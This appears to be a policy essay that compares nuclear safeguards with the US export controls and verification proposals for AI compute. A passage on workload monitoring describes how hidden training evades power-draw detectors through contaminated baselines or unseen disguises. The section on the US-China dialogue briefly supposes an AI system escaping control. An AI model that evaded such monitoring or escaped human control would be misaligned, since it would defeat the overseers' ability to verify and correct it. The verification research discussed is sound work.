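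Inspection is the more serious dispute. Saudi Arabia has accepted a bilateral safeguards agreement with the United States, which the IAEA would carry out, instead of the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could visit a "covered site" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there, and Riyadh would have to give them a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. But covered sites are only those where the two countries cooperate, so inspectors could not follow up a suspicion about a building somewhere else, which the Additional Protocol would allow. According to FDD's *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), Washington has nuclear agreements covering 51 countries that have the protocol in force and only two that do not.

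*The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (War on the Rocks, 2026) offers the most careful defence of the text. Its author had earlier urged Congress to seek changes but became less worried after reading the published version. Saudi Arabia must do its sensitive work at covered sites and only with the United States, so if it complies, inspectors will see all of that work. If it cheats, the IAEA can request a special inspection under the ordinary safeguards agreement. The agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance under the same kind of agreement in 2005. The article adds that the terms should be evaluated the same way whoever the recipient is.

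That is the right test, and the agreement does not pass it comfortably. A contributor to the Center on Global Energy Policy's collection points out that the IAEA has rarely if ever used special inspections, and that without access beyond covered sites it will be unable to reach the broader conclusion for Saudi Arabia. Few American officials would accept an arrangement with Iran that kept inspectors away from undeclared sites. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard proliferation specialist, told NPR that Iran was now less likely to agree to intrusive inspections if its rival Saudi Arabia did not have to. The agreement may also stretch the suppliers' 2011 criteria. American lawyers could argue that a bilateral agreement run by the IAEA counts as an "appropriate" interim arrangement, but the text does not commit Saudi Arabia to adopt the protocol later.

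Supporters reply that the realistic alternative is a Saudi programme with Chinese or Russian help and fewer conditions. This is a serious argument for selling reactors but a weaker one for enrichment, because FDD found no public evidence that either country had offered Riyadh enrichment technology.

As of early December 2026, the agreement had not taken effect. Trump had sent it to Congress on 24 August, and the 90-day review began on 14 September. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) gives 13 December as the review's last day, while WPXI reports that the agreement could take effect after 14 December. Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey had introduced a resolution to block it and expected a vote within days, but they would need majorities in both chambers and probably enough votes to override a veto.

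After the review, the two governments must still exchange diplomatic letters, and the IAEA's Board must approve the safeguards arrangement, before cooperation starts. Trump also insists that Saudi Arabia first recognise Israel by joining the Abraham Accords, although AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) notes that the text contains no such condition.

Two side letters remain classified, so nobody outside government can fully assess the terms. If a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) is correct, the American veto is temporary, because Riyadh would be free to enrich alone or with another country after ten years if the study went against it.

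### Adjusting inspection to the state

The IAEA has tried to apply the same criteria to every state while treating states differently. Until the 1990s it allocated inspections mainly by the amount and form of nuclear material each state declared. This was even-handed, but it sent inspectors most often to countries with large civilian nuclear industries, such as Canada, West Germany and Japan, while Iraq built secret plants. Under the present state-level approach, the agency draws up a separate plan for each country, based on the ways that country could obtain weapon material.

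To draw up the plan, analysts consider six factors: the type of safeguards agreement and the latest conclusion about the state; its nuclear industry and technical skills; the quality of its own accounting system; which inspection methods the agency can use there; how well the state cooperates; and what past inspections have shown. Two countries with identical reactors can therefore receive different numbers of visits.

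Russia led the objections when member states debated the approach between 2012 and 2014. Its diplomats argued that safeguards should rest on legal agreements and measurements that every state can understand in advance. They feared that a flexible system would let officials treat America's friends more leniently than its opponents, especially if the agency relied on intelligence from other governments. Several non-aligned states, including Iran, had similar worries. The forged Niger documents were an earlier example of unreliable third-party intelligence, though the IAEA exposed that forgery.

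The IAEA replied in reports to its Board in 2013 and 2014 that the factors are objective and technical and exclude political considerations, and that the approach gives inspectors no new legal powers. It also said that it checks information from other governments against its own findings and applies the approach to every state with a safeguards agreement.

Most of the six factors can be checked against facts, but cooperation is partly a matter of opinion. An inspector might see a two-day delay as bureaucracy in one country and obstruction in another. Russia was right that judgement enters the process, but the old system also rested on a judgement that only declared material mattered. The agency could answer the objection better by publishing more of its reasoning. It keeps each state's plan confidential, partly to prevent a cheat from learning where inspectors will look, so outsiders cannot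 check whether it treats similar states alike.

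## How do governments treat AI compute held by allies and by rivals?

No international agency inspects AI compute, and no treaty gives states equal rights to it. The nearest thing to a general system is American export control, because American companies design most of the leading AI chips. Its rules explicitly treat buyers differently by country. In late 2026 Nvidia can sell its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best, to a Japanese company without a licence. Sales to Saudi, Chinese and Iranian companies need one. American officials presume they will approve Saudi applications, review Chinese ones case by case, and presume they will refuse Iranian ones. The chip is the same each time, so the holder clearly matters, but the official texts are less clear about why.

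### The ranking Washington withdrew

The most explicit ranking of countries came in the AI Diffusion Rule, which Joe Biden's administration issued in its last week, in January 2025. The rule put countries in three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Britain, could buy chips almost freely. States under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, could expect to be refused. All other countries, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Poland and Switzerland, were in a middle group that faced limits on purchases. South Korea ranked with Japan and above Brazil, although Washington has been more permissive towards Brazil than South Korea over enrichment.

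Ordinary buyers in each middle-group country shared a cap of about 50,000 advanced chips, which their government could double by making an agreement with Washington, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*. The legal cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap allowed just under 50,000 of them.

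Companies could get more compute by becoming "validated end users", which required them to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff, and to limit how much compute they placed in any one country. An American or allied company with worldwide approval could put no more than 7% of its AI compute in a single middle-group country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department's export control office, gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for some of the security requirements.

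The rule also covered the weights of advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) if the developer had not published them and training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 50,000 H200s would perform that many operations in about two months. A country subject to the cap could therefore still have trained a very large model, but only by using most of its chips.

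The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. In July 2026 the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that he planned no replacement, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Four months later the bureau formally repealed the rule, but the same document ranked countries again, with fewer limits on most of them.

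### The rules in late 2026

The table shows how the United States treats exports of H200s and similar chips. It draws on A&O Shearman's analysis of the November rule, *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), and on the separate rule for the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

| Destination | Licence needed? | How officials review applications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea and other close allies | No | Not applicable |
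| UAE | Not for its government or listed companies | Approval presumed for others |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Approval presumed |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is an American company and the exporter reports monthly | Depends on the application |
| China | Yes | Case by case; refusal presumed for faster chips |
| Iran | Yes | Refusal presumed |

In every country, including allied ones, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies based in China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H200s. Before this rule, a Chinese company could legally rent American chips that it could not buy. The limit is low compared with the Diffusion Rule's country cap, and 750 H200s would need more than ten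 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Alliances with the United States explain the top and bottom of the table fairly well but not the middle. Thailand is an American treaty ally, and Brazil is a party to the Rio Treaty. The UAE has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, yet some of its companies can import chips more freely than Thai or Brazilian ones. The bureau chose the five countries in the fourth row because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up in China, not because it objected to their own governments' plans.

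### A Gulf approval and a Chinese one

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, or their equivalent. Two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for Chinese buyers to obtain Nvidia's H200. The GB300 has more than twice the H200's processing performance, so the two approvals differ in chip quality as well as terms.

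| | G42 in Abu Dhabi | Buyers in China |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Nvidia GB300 or equivalent | Nvidia H200, AMD MI325X or slower |
| Quantity | Up to 35,000 | No fixed number; at most half of the US shipments of the same product |
| Security conditions | A compliance framework approved by the Commerce Department, and reporting | Customer screening, limits on remote access, and tests in an American laboratory |
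| Economic conditions | Matching investment in the United States | No delay to American orders; a 25% payment to the US government |
| Official reasons | Partnership, investment and export controls | American leadership in AI |
| Deliveries | No public total | No public total |

The Chinese quota could still be large. For every 100,000 H200s that Nvidia ships to American customers, it could ask to send 50,000 to China, as many as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an ordinary middle-group country. Officials must approve each application and can refuse it even if the exporter meets every condition.

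Export approval has not always led to delivery. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that it had earned nothing from the small amounts of H200s Washington had approved for China, and that it did not know whether Beijing would let them in. The evidence of delivery to the Gulf is slightly better. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE under earlier licences. That figure covers Microsoft's own data centres, so it does not show how many chips G42 has received.

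The UAE's position improved again in July 2026, when a new US rule gave licence-free access to its government and ten companies, eight of them American. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, the country's work to stop illicit trade, and its help during Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran). Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) adds that the arrangement depends on matching investment in American AI infrastructure. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had promised after the earlier approval that everything the company built in the UAE would be "matched exactly in the United States", according to Oneindia's *UAE G42 Receives US Approval For Advanced AI Chips*.

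Security also mattered. G42 had worked with the Chinese company Huawei, and American officials wanted it to remove Chinese equipment before they would trust it with advanced chips. G42 agreed, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The approval therefore followed both a change in conduct and an offer of money, and the public record cannot show which counted for more. Many countries have decent export controls, but few can invest as much as the UAE, so money probably helps explain why the UAE moved ahead of other partners.

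Trump allowed H200 sales to China in December 2025, although China had offered neither an alliance nor matching investment. He required that the US government receive 25% of the revenue, and his officials have also argued that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Commercial interest can evidently lead a government to sell a rival some chips, though not the best ones.

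### Permission that follows the chip

The November rule closely resembles American consent rights over Japan's spent fuel, because in both cases the supplier keeps some control after delivery. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre in an allied country that imported its chips without a licence would still need American authorisation to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of compute to such companies have 90 days to apply.

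The chip rules differ from Japan's nuclear agreement mainly in who agrees to the terms. Japan negotiated its agreement and received thirty years of advance consent, while the chip rules are American regulations that Washington can change without asking the country where the data centre stands. The chip rules also lack an independent inspector like the IAEA. Exporters have to rely largely on a data centre's records of its own customers, and must treat a refusal to supply enough information as a warning sign.

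Washington has gone further with the UAE and asked for a change of ownership. *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* (Akin Gump, 2026) identifies the two Emirati companies on the July list as G42 and its subsidiary Core42. Unless they become American companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to keep their status. American nuclear negotiators never asked Japan for a similar change. The request suggests that Washington does not fully trust the new arrangement, since a fully trusted partner could remain Emirati.

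### Three different fears

American policy combines three fears that call for different evidence.

One concern is that a rival's armed forces will use the chips, for example to design weapons, analyse intelligence or control drones. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its 2022 and 2023 controls on China were needed to restrict chips "critical for military advantage". The most relevant evidence is the buyer's identity and links to the army. But a general-purpose chip can be switched from hospital work to military work within a day, so its owner's civilian status offers limited reassurance.

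The fear of diversion is that someone other than the buyer will get or use the chips. An honest company in Malaysia might unknowingly resell chips to a smuggler or rent them to a customer that hides its Chinese owner. The bureau can therefore restrict exports to Singapore or Thailand without suspecting either government of wanting anything forbidden. Good records and screening should ease this fear, whatever the two countries' relations with Washington.

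A government may also fear a rival's lead in advanced AI even if the rival never misuses the technology. If American officials think leadership in AI brings economic and military power, they have a reason to limit Chinese compute even if China uses every chip to train harmless commercial models.

The details of the rules show how much the last fear matters. The January rule is meant to keep a buyer country's AI capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and it protects supplies to American customers. In November the bureau exempted "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or social media posts, from the limit on remote access, but not systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. The exemption separates an established kind of AI from the kind in which the two countries are competing most intensely. It does not simply separate civilian from military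 use, since a Chinese company's customer-service chatbot is as civilian as its shopping recommendations.

Trump's remarks fit this reading. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he suggested Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. An older chip is nearly as useful for analysing satellite images as it was when new, but its owner will be further behind those with the latest chips.

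A chip restriction alone therefore cannot show that Washington infers a prohibited purpose. In the nuclear cases, the non-nuclear states had promised not to build a particular weapon, and p in the decision rule was the probability that a state wanted one anyway. Neither China nor the United States has promised to keep AI compute out of military use. If Washington fears falling behind, the expected harm can be large even when p is zero. The Diffusion Rule's limits on Poland and Switzerland are a clearer example, since nobody supposed that either country was planning an attack.

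Approving a sale is equally weak evidence that a government trusts the buyer. The bureau agreed to consider H200 sales to China, but it required customer checks, laboratory tests and lists of remote users. Officials may have decided that the revenue and influence were worth the remaining risk.

### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials mostly describe American chip policy as an attempt to hold China back. Before the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn, China's commerce ministry called it an abuse of export controls. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. After the November rule, the ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. Beijing does not appear to have issued anything about Japanese or South Korean data centres comparable to the January 2026 report on Japan's plutonium.

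This complaint is partly right, because American officials openly say they want to keep a lead, but it leaves out real military reasons. China's armed forces have made AI a priority, and government policy encourages civilian companies to share technology with them.

A Chinese official could make the same argument about American compute, which also has both civilian and military uses. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, four leading American AI developers. Their data centres serve both office workers and soldiers, and American law doesn't require the companies to keep the two apart. Each government may still reasonably worry more about the other's compute, since it expects to use its own for defence.

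China also distrusts the chips it is allowed to buy. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited proposals in Congress for chips that could report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical proof. But the suspicion has some basis, because Washington wants more control over chips after delivery. It may also suit Beijing, because it encourages Chinese companies to buy domestic chips.

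### The states in between

Singapore has close defence ties with Washington and large trade with China, and avoids choosing between them. Its government was reviewing the November rule the day after its release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). In February 2025 a minister, Tan See Leng, had tried to answer the charge of diversion by saying that chips physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, even though Nvidia billed far more of its sales there. Companies often pay through a Singapore office for goods they install elsewhere, so the billing figures overstate how many chips enter the country.

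There is still reason to worry. Later the same month, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case involving servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia. The case shows that goods were moving in ways suppliers had not been told about, which an American official could reasonably cite in favour of a licence requirement. It also shows that the local authorities were willing to act, which a Singaporean official could cite against one.

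Malaysia has chosen to offer more information. In 2025 it began requiring permits to re-export advanced American AI chips, and in November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The new American rule still listed Malaysia among the five. If Malaysia's controls had counted for as much as the UAE's, the two countries might have received more similar treatment, though Malaysia has far more data centres serving Chinese companies.

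Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients based in the United States are exempt from the new country licences if their suppliers report monthly. An American company in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the country's data centres, can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian company next door. The owner's nationality matters here even when the building, the local law and the chip are the same.

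### What the US-China dialogue has produced

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the American administration's preferred name for advanced AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

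On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his hope that the talks would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later, on the day the new limits on remote access took effect.

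Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reporting that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent's version goes well beyond the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government appears to have published a joint text showing what Trump and Xi agreed.

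The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that, by Beijing's account, the US and China pledged more cooperation on AI, but they announced no major breakthrough. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese summary of the meeting mentioned chips. At the regional summit that week, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine. His position makes an agreement on inspections or limits unlikely for now.

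An incident channel could still be useful if an AI system escaped control or attacked a foreign network, because a quick explanation might keep the other side from assuming the attack was deliberate. Neither government has announced any use of the channel. The published agenda does not require either country to disclose how much compute it has or how that compute is used, so it gives them little new evidence for judging each other's data centres.

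## What could make a rival's AI compute credible as civilian?

If Beijing wanted to convince Washington that a large data centre was purely civilian, the two would first have to agree on what "civilian" means, because neither has promised to keep AI compute out of military use. Beijing would then need evidence. Governments that accept another state's nuclear plants rely on some mix of a plausible civilian need, a count of the nuclear material, outside inspection, a good record, and a supplier's power to withhold what the plants depend on. Each has a rough equivalent for compute, but most reveal much less about chips than about uranium.

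### Need, quantity and speed

A reactor of a given size burns a predictable amount of fuel, so an analyst can calculate that Brazil's Resende plant falls short of what the Angra reactors use. Nobody can calculate a data centre's civilian needs this way, because a company that doubles its chips can train a larger model, serve more customers or let the model work longer on each answer, and cheaper computing tends to create new uses. Money and electricity limit demand in practice, but they limit military users too. A huge data centre without paying customers would look odd, but companies build ahead of demand, governments subsidise them, and much of the work is internal research that no customer pays for. A state can therefore declare a civilian need for almost any number of chips.

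Compute also has no equivalent of the significant quantity. The IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium is a convention, but physics sets a minimum for any given bomb design. With chips, an operator can trade quantity for time:

days needed = operations required ÷ (chips × useful operations per chip per day)

The table applies this to a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the withdrawn Diffusion Rule, on H200 chips working at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

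| H200 chips | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 40,000 | 73 days |
| 10,000 | 292 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years |

No row marks a natural boundary. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, loosely defines large-scale use as thousands of chips for several months. It avoids a more precise definition because that could wrongly suggest that a particular quantity is known to matter. Better algorithms also reduce the operations needed for a given ability, so a threshold that is sensible today will be too high in a few years.

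Counting chips is still enough to verify one kind of agreement, in which two states cap how much compute each can own. A verifier would only have to check that neither state had undeclared clusters (groups of chips wired to work together), and would not need to know what the chips were doing.

Any rule about how compute is used is hard to verify because the use can change quickly. Centrifuge operators who want weapon-grade uranium have to re-pipe their cascades or run the product through again, but a data centre operator only has to load different software. In one recent experiment, an H200 switched between answering prompts and training a small model, sometimes training for as little as five seconds at a time. Moving a large job onto thousands of chips takes longer because the operator must copy data and coordinate the machines, but a few hours can be enough. An inspection is therefore weak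 evidence of how the chips will be used the next day. Computing also leaves nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors collect with swabs, and its product is a file that the owner can copy to another building.

### Why inspectors might see too much

States can negotiate inspections of civilian industry more easily for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, given a technology's appearance, the way states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it. When the two uses look alike, a verifier needs closer access. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When its use is widespread, close access is risky because inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others.

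| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel plants: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart, but nuclear plants have few uses. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to spy on their nuclear industry, but they did not raise concerns about secrets outside it. They also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

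Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989, when satellites were both hard to identify as civilian and widely used. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, so verifying a ban would have required close inspection. By the 1980s satellites also supported much of the American military and many businesses, and Ronald Reagan's administration told Congress in 1984 that disclosing enough to verify a ban could create an unacceptable risk.

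It is hard to verify that a data centre is civilian, partly because one building may run a bank's fraud checks, a drug company's research and an air force's logistics on identical machines. Inspection could also expose the owner's secrets. An IAEA inspector can weigh uranium without learning how the centrifuges work, but the best evidence of what a cluster did is the code, data and weights that its owner most wants to protect. The most valuable of these secrets is often a trained model, and anyone who copies its weights has the finished product. Baker and colleagues note that declaring who owns chips reveals much less than declaring how they are used.

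Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the bottom right of the table, which they call the "dead zone", and predict that agreements to limit it will fail. This forecast is less convincing than their historical analysis. Only five technologies in their data belong in the dead zone, and they left out components such as microprocessors, so AI chips would not have been included. The forecast is also mainly about the software inside military AI systems, while large data centres are conspicuous and relatively specialised.

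Civilian and military uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964 partly because the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the country's nuclear forces. By the early 1970s the military missiles were in hardened silos, and American analysts could tell the two apart. Governments could similarly move their military AI into separate data centres. Their remaining data centres would then be easier to present as civilian, although a rival would still have to believe that the separation was complete.

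Engineers are also trying to reduce the secrecy problem. In confidential computing, both sides approve a test program in advance, a protected chip runs it on encrypted data, and the verifier receives little more than a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has used the technique in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic. They also expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, which matters greatly when the other party is a foreign intelligence service.

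### A past record and a supplier's leverage

Japan has more than twenty years of favourable IAEA findings. No state has a comparable record for compute, because none has made declarations under an international system that checks them. The nearest thing to a bad record is smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are uncertain because researchers extrapolate from the schemes that investigators uncovered. They are evidence that buyers evaded American rules, but not that the Chinese government broke a promise of its own or that its army got the chips.

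A rival would need years of checked declarations to build a good record. That record would probably lose its value faster than a nuclear one, because operators replace chips every few years and can change what they run at any time.

A few governments could deny a rival its next generation of AI chips because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. These governments would have less control over the chips the rival already owns. A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, while a delivered chip can run for years without help from its maker.

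Some proposals would restore that dependence by making chips stop working unless someone abroad renews their licences. A rival would then have to accept a foreign off-switch in its data centres, and Beijing already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain back doors. Current American rules are milder and require overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, as Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* explains. Either kind of leverage might reassure Washington about Chinese compute, but neither gives Beijing any information about American data centres. The leverage also shrinks as China makes more of its own chips.

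### Proposals for checking compute

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a chip registry, and seven include on-site inspectors. The proposals focus more on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden ones, although Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden ones to fail first as smaller clusters become dangerous.

| Measure | What it could prove | What it would miss | Has anyone tested it? |
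|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each registered chip | Unregistered chips, and all use | Outside researchers have traced many owners |
| Location check | That a chip is within a certain distance of a server | What the chip does and who rents it | CSET has simulated costs and detection |
| Declared training runs | That a declared run took place as described | Runs nobody declared | Researchers have demonstrated a protocol |
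| Workload monitoring | That a chip is doing only the kind of work declared | The purpose of that work | In laboratories, on individual chips |
| Inspectors | That chips are present, connected or switched off | Software, hidden sites, and changes between visits | For decades in nuclear plants, but not under an AI treaty |

A registry would begin at the factory, with each seller reporting where its chips went. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute as suited to this because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Chips already in use are harder to list. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research institute that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably find data centres above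 about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and may miss smaller ones. A hidden site of that size could perform 10²⁶ operations in under ten months.

The most promising location check depends on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 km away. Delays can make the chip seem further away than it is but never closer, provided the reply comes from that chip. Tavenner reports that a review of several methods by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only this one and physical inspection to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing check. IAPS's *Location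 Verification for AI Chips* concludes that software alone could verify location fairly cheaply, and that a central registry would make the results more useful.

In 2026 a House committee passed a bill that would require location tracking for exported chips, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. Tracking would help with the fear of diversion, but it would help less with chips that a rival holds openly on its own territory, because their location is rarely in doubt.

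To verify a declared training run, the operator would hand over the code, the data and copies of the model saved during training, and the verifier would rerun parts of it to see whether the results matched. The results may not match exactly even if the operator is honest, because computers round numbers and adding them in a different order gives a slightly different total. Baker and colleagues list six such sources of mismatch when running a finished model and think engineers can remove all of them. A log of runs without reruns would be much weaker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that an operator could make one large run look like several small ones.

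Monitoring workloads could help detect undeclared runs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He trained a detector only on permitted work, which was idling and inference (running a finished model). The detector flagged anything that looked different, and it caught all 188 episodes in which the chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds.

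The detector depends on an honest sample of permitted work. When Kimpson contaminated that sample, the detector could miss hidden training without raising an alarm. Two earlier experiments in 2026 instead used labelled examples to teach software to recognise training. The software reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell to about half or less against some disguises it had not seen before.

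Scale is the next difficulty. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. A verifier could also ignore any alarm that did not occur on many chips at once, since a large training run needs many chips working together. But the detector was tested on one chip with a small model, which is too little to tell how well that would work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster and the outside world instead, which would need far fewer devices but is so far only a schematic design.

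Even perfect monitoring of this kind would show only whether compute was being used for training or inference, not whether the work was civilian or military. For example, companies train models to recommend films, and armed forces can use inference to pick targets.

Governments could introduce inspectors sooner than any other measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as deployable now, but notes that they need many people and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would add permanent monitoring at declared sites and require operators to switch chips off wherever the available checks were not good enough. These measures would be effective but expensive, and a government would accept them only if it were very worried about AI.

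### Two states with 100,000 chips each

Suppose two states have promised to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations. Each owns 100,000 H200s and declares ordinary commercial work for 60,000 of them. State A keeps the other 40,000 for repairs and future growth. State B is using its other 40,000 for a secret training run, which will pass the threshold after 73 days. An observer who does not know which state is which starts by giving each a 50% chance of being the one hiding a training run.

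An observer without access sees two sites of roughly 100 megawatts and two identical declarations. Busy chips draw more power than idle ones, so a good estimate of electricity use might reveal that State B is running more chips than it admits. But the estimate might be poor, and State A might also be using extra power to test its spare chips.

If a verified count confirms that two states each have 100,000 chips, an observer knows the most that either could do with them. This helps in judging possible harm, but not in distinguishing between the two states.

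Verifying the declared work on only the 60,000 chips helps little, because State B has every reason to use those as declared. The check has to cover all 100,000. State A can then switch off its spare chips and prove it by simple means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of stacking them on a table instead of in server racks. State B has to stop its run, disguise it as declared work or refuse the inspection.

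The table shows the observer's suspicion updated with Bayes' rule. The calculation uses invented pass rates, with an honest state passing either workload check 95% of the time, and a cheating one passing the partial check 90% of the time and the full check 10% of the time.

| Access | What the observer learns | Suspicion of a state that passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Both states make the same claim | 50% |
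| Verified count | Both own 100,000 chips | 50% |
| Verified work on 60,000 chips | The declared work is real | 49% |
| Verified work or shutdown on all 100,000 | No known chip is hiding a training run | About 10% |

The last figure depends mostly on the assumed 10%, and nobody has tested a full check on a cluster of this size. The figure also does not account for chips at undeclared sites.

If State A refused the full check to protect its customers' secrets, it would look just like State B, much as Iran's refusal to open its bombed sites could reflect either fear or concealment. If State B were using its spare chips to analyse satellite photographs for its air force, it would not have broken the promise, and a monitor would correctly report that the chips were running inference. To learn what the inference was for, the observer would have to read the model's inputs and outputs, and few governments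 would let a rival do that.

### How far nuclear experience carries over

There is a good case that lessons from nuclear verification apply to AI compute. The IAEA asks whether a state's declarations are correct and complete, and Baker and colleagues built their framework for compute from the same two questions. Like enriched uranium, AI chips are hard to make, and few plants can make them. The nuclear system also began with large gaps. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before governments agreed the Additional Protocol, so an early system for compute could be useful without being complete. Brazil and Argentina's joint agency shows that even rivals can let each other's inspectors in.

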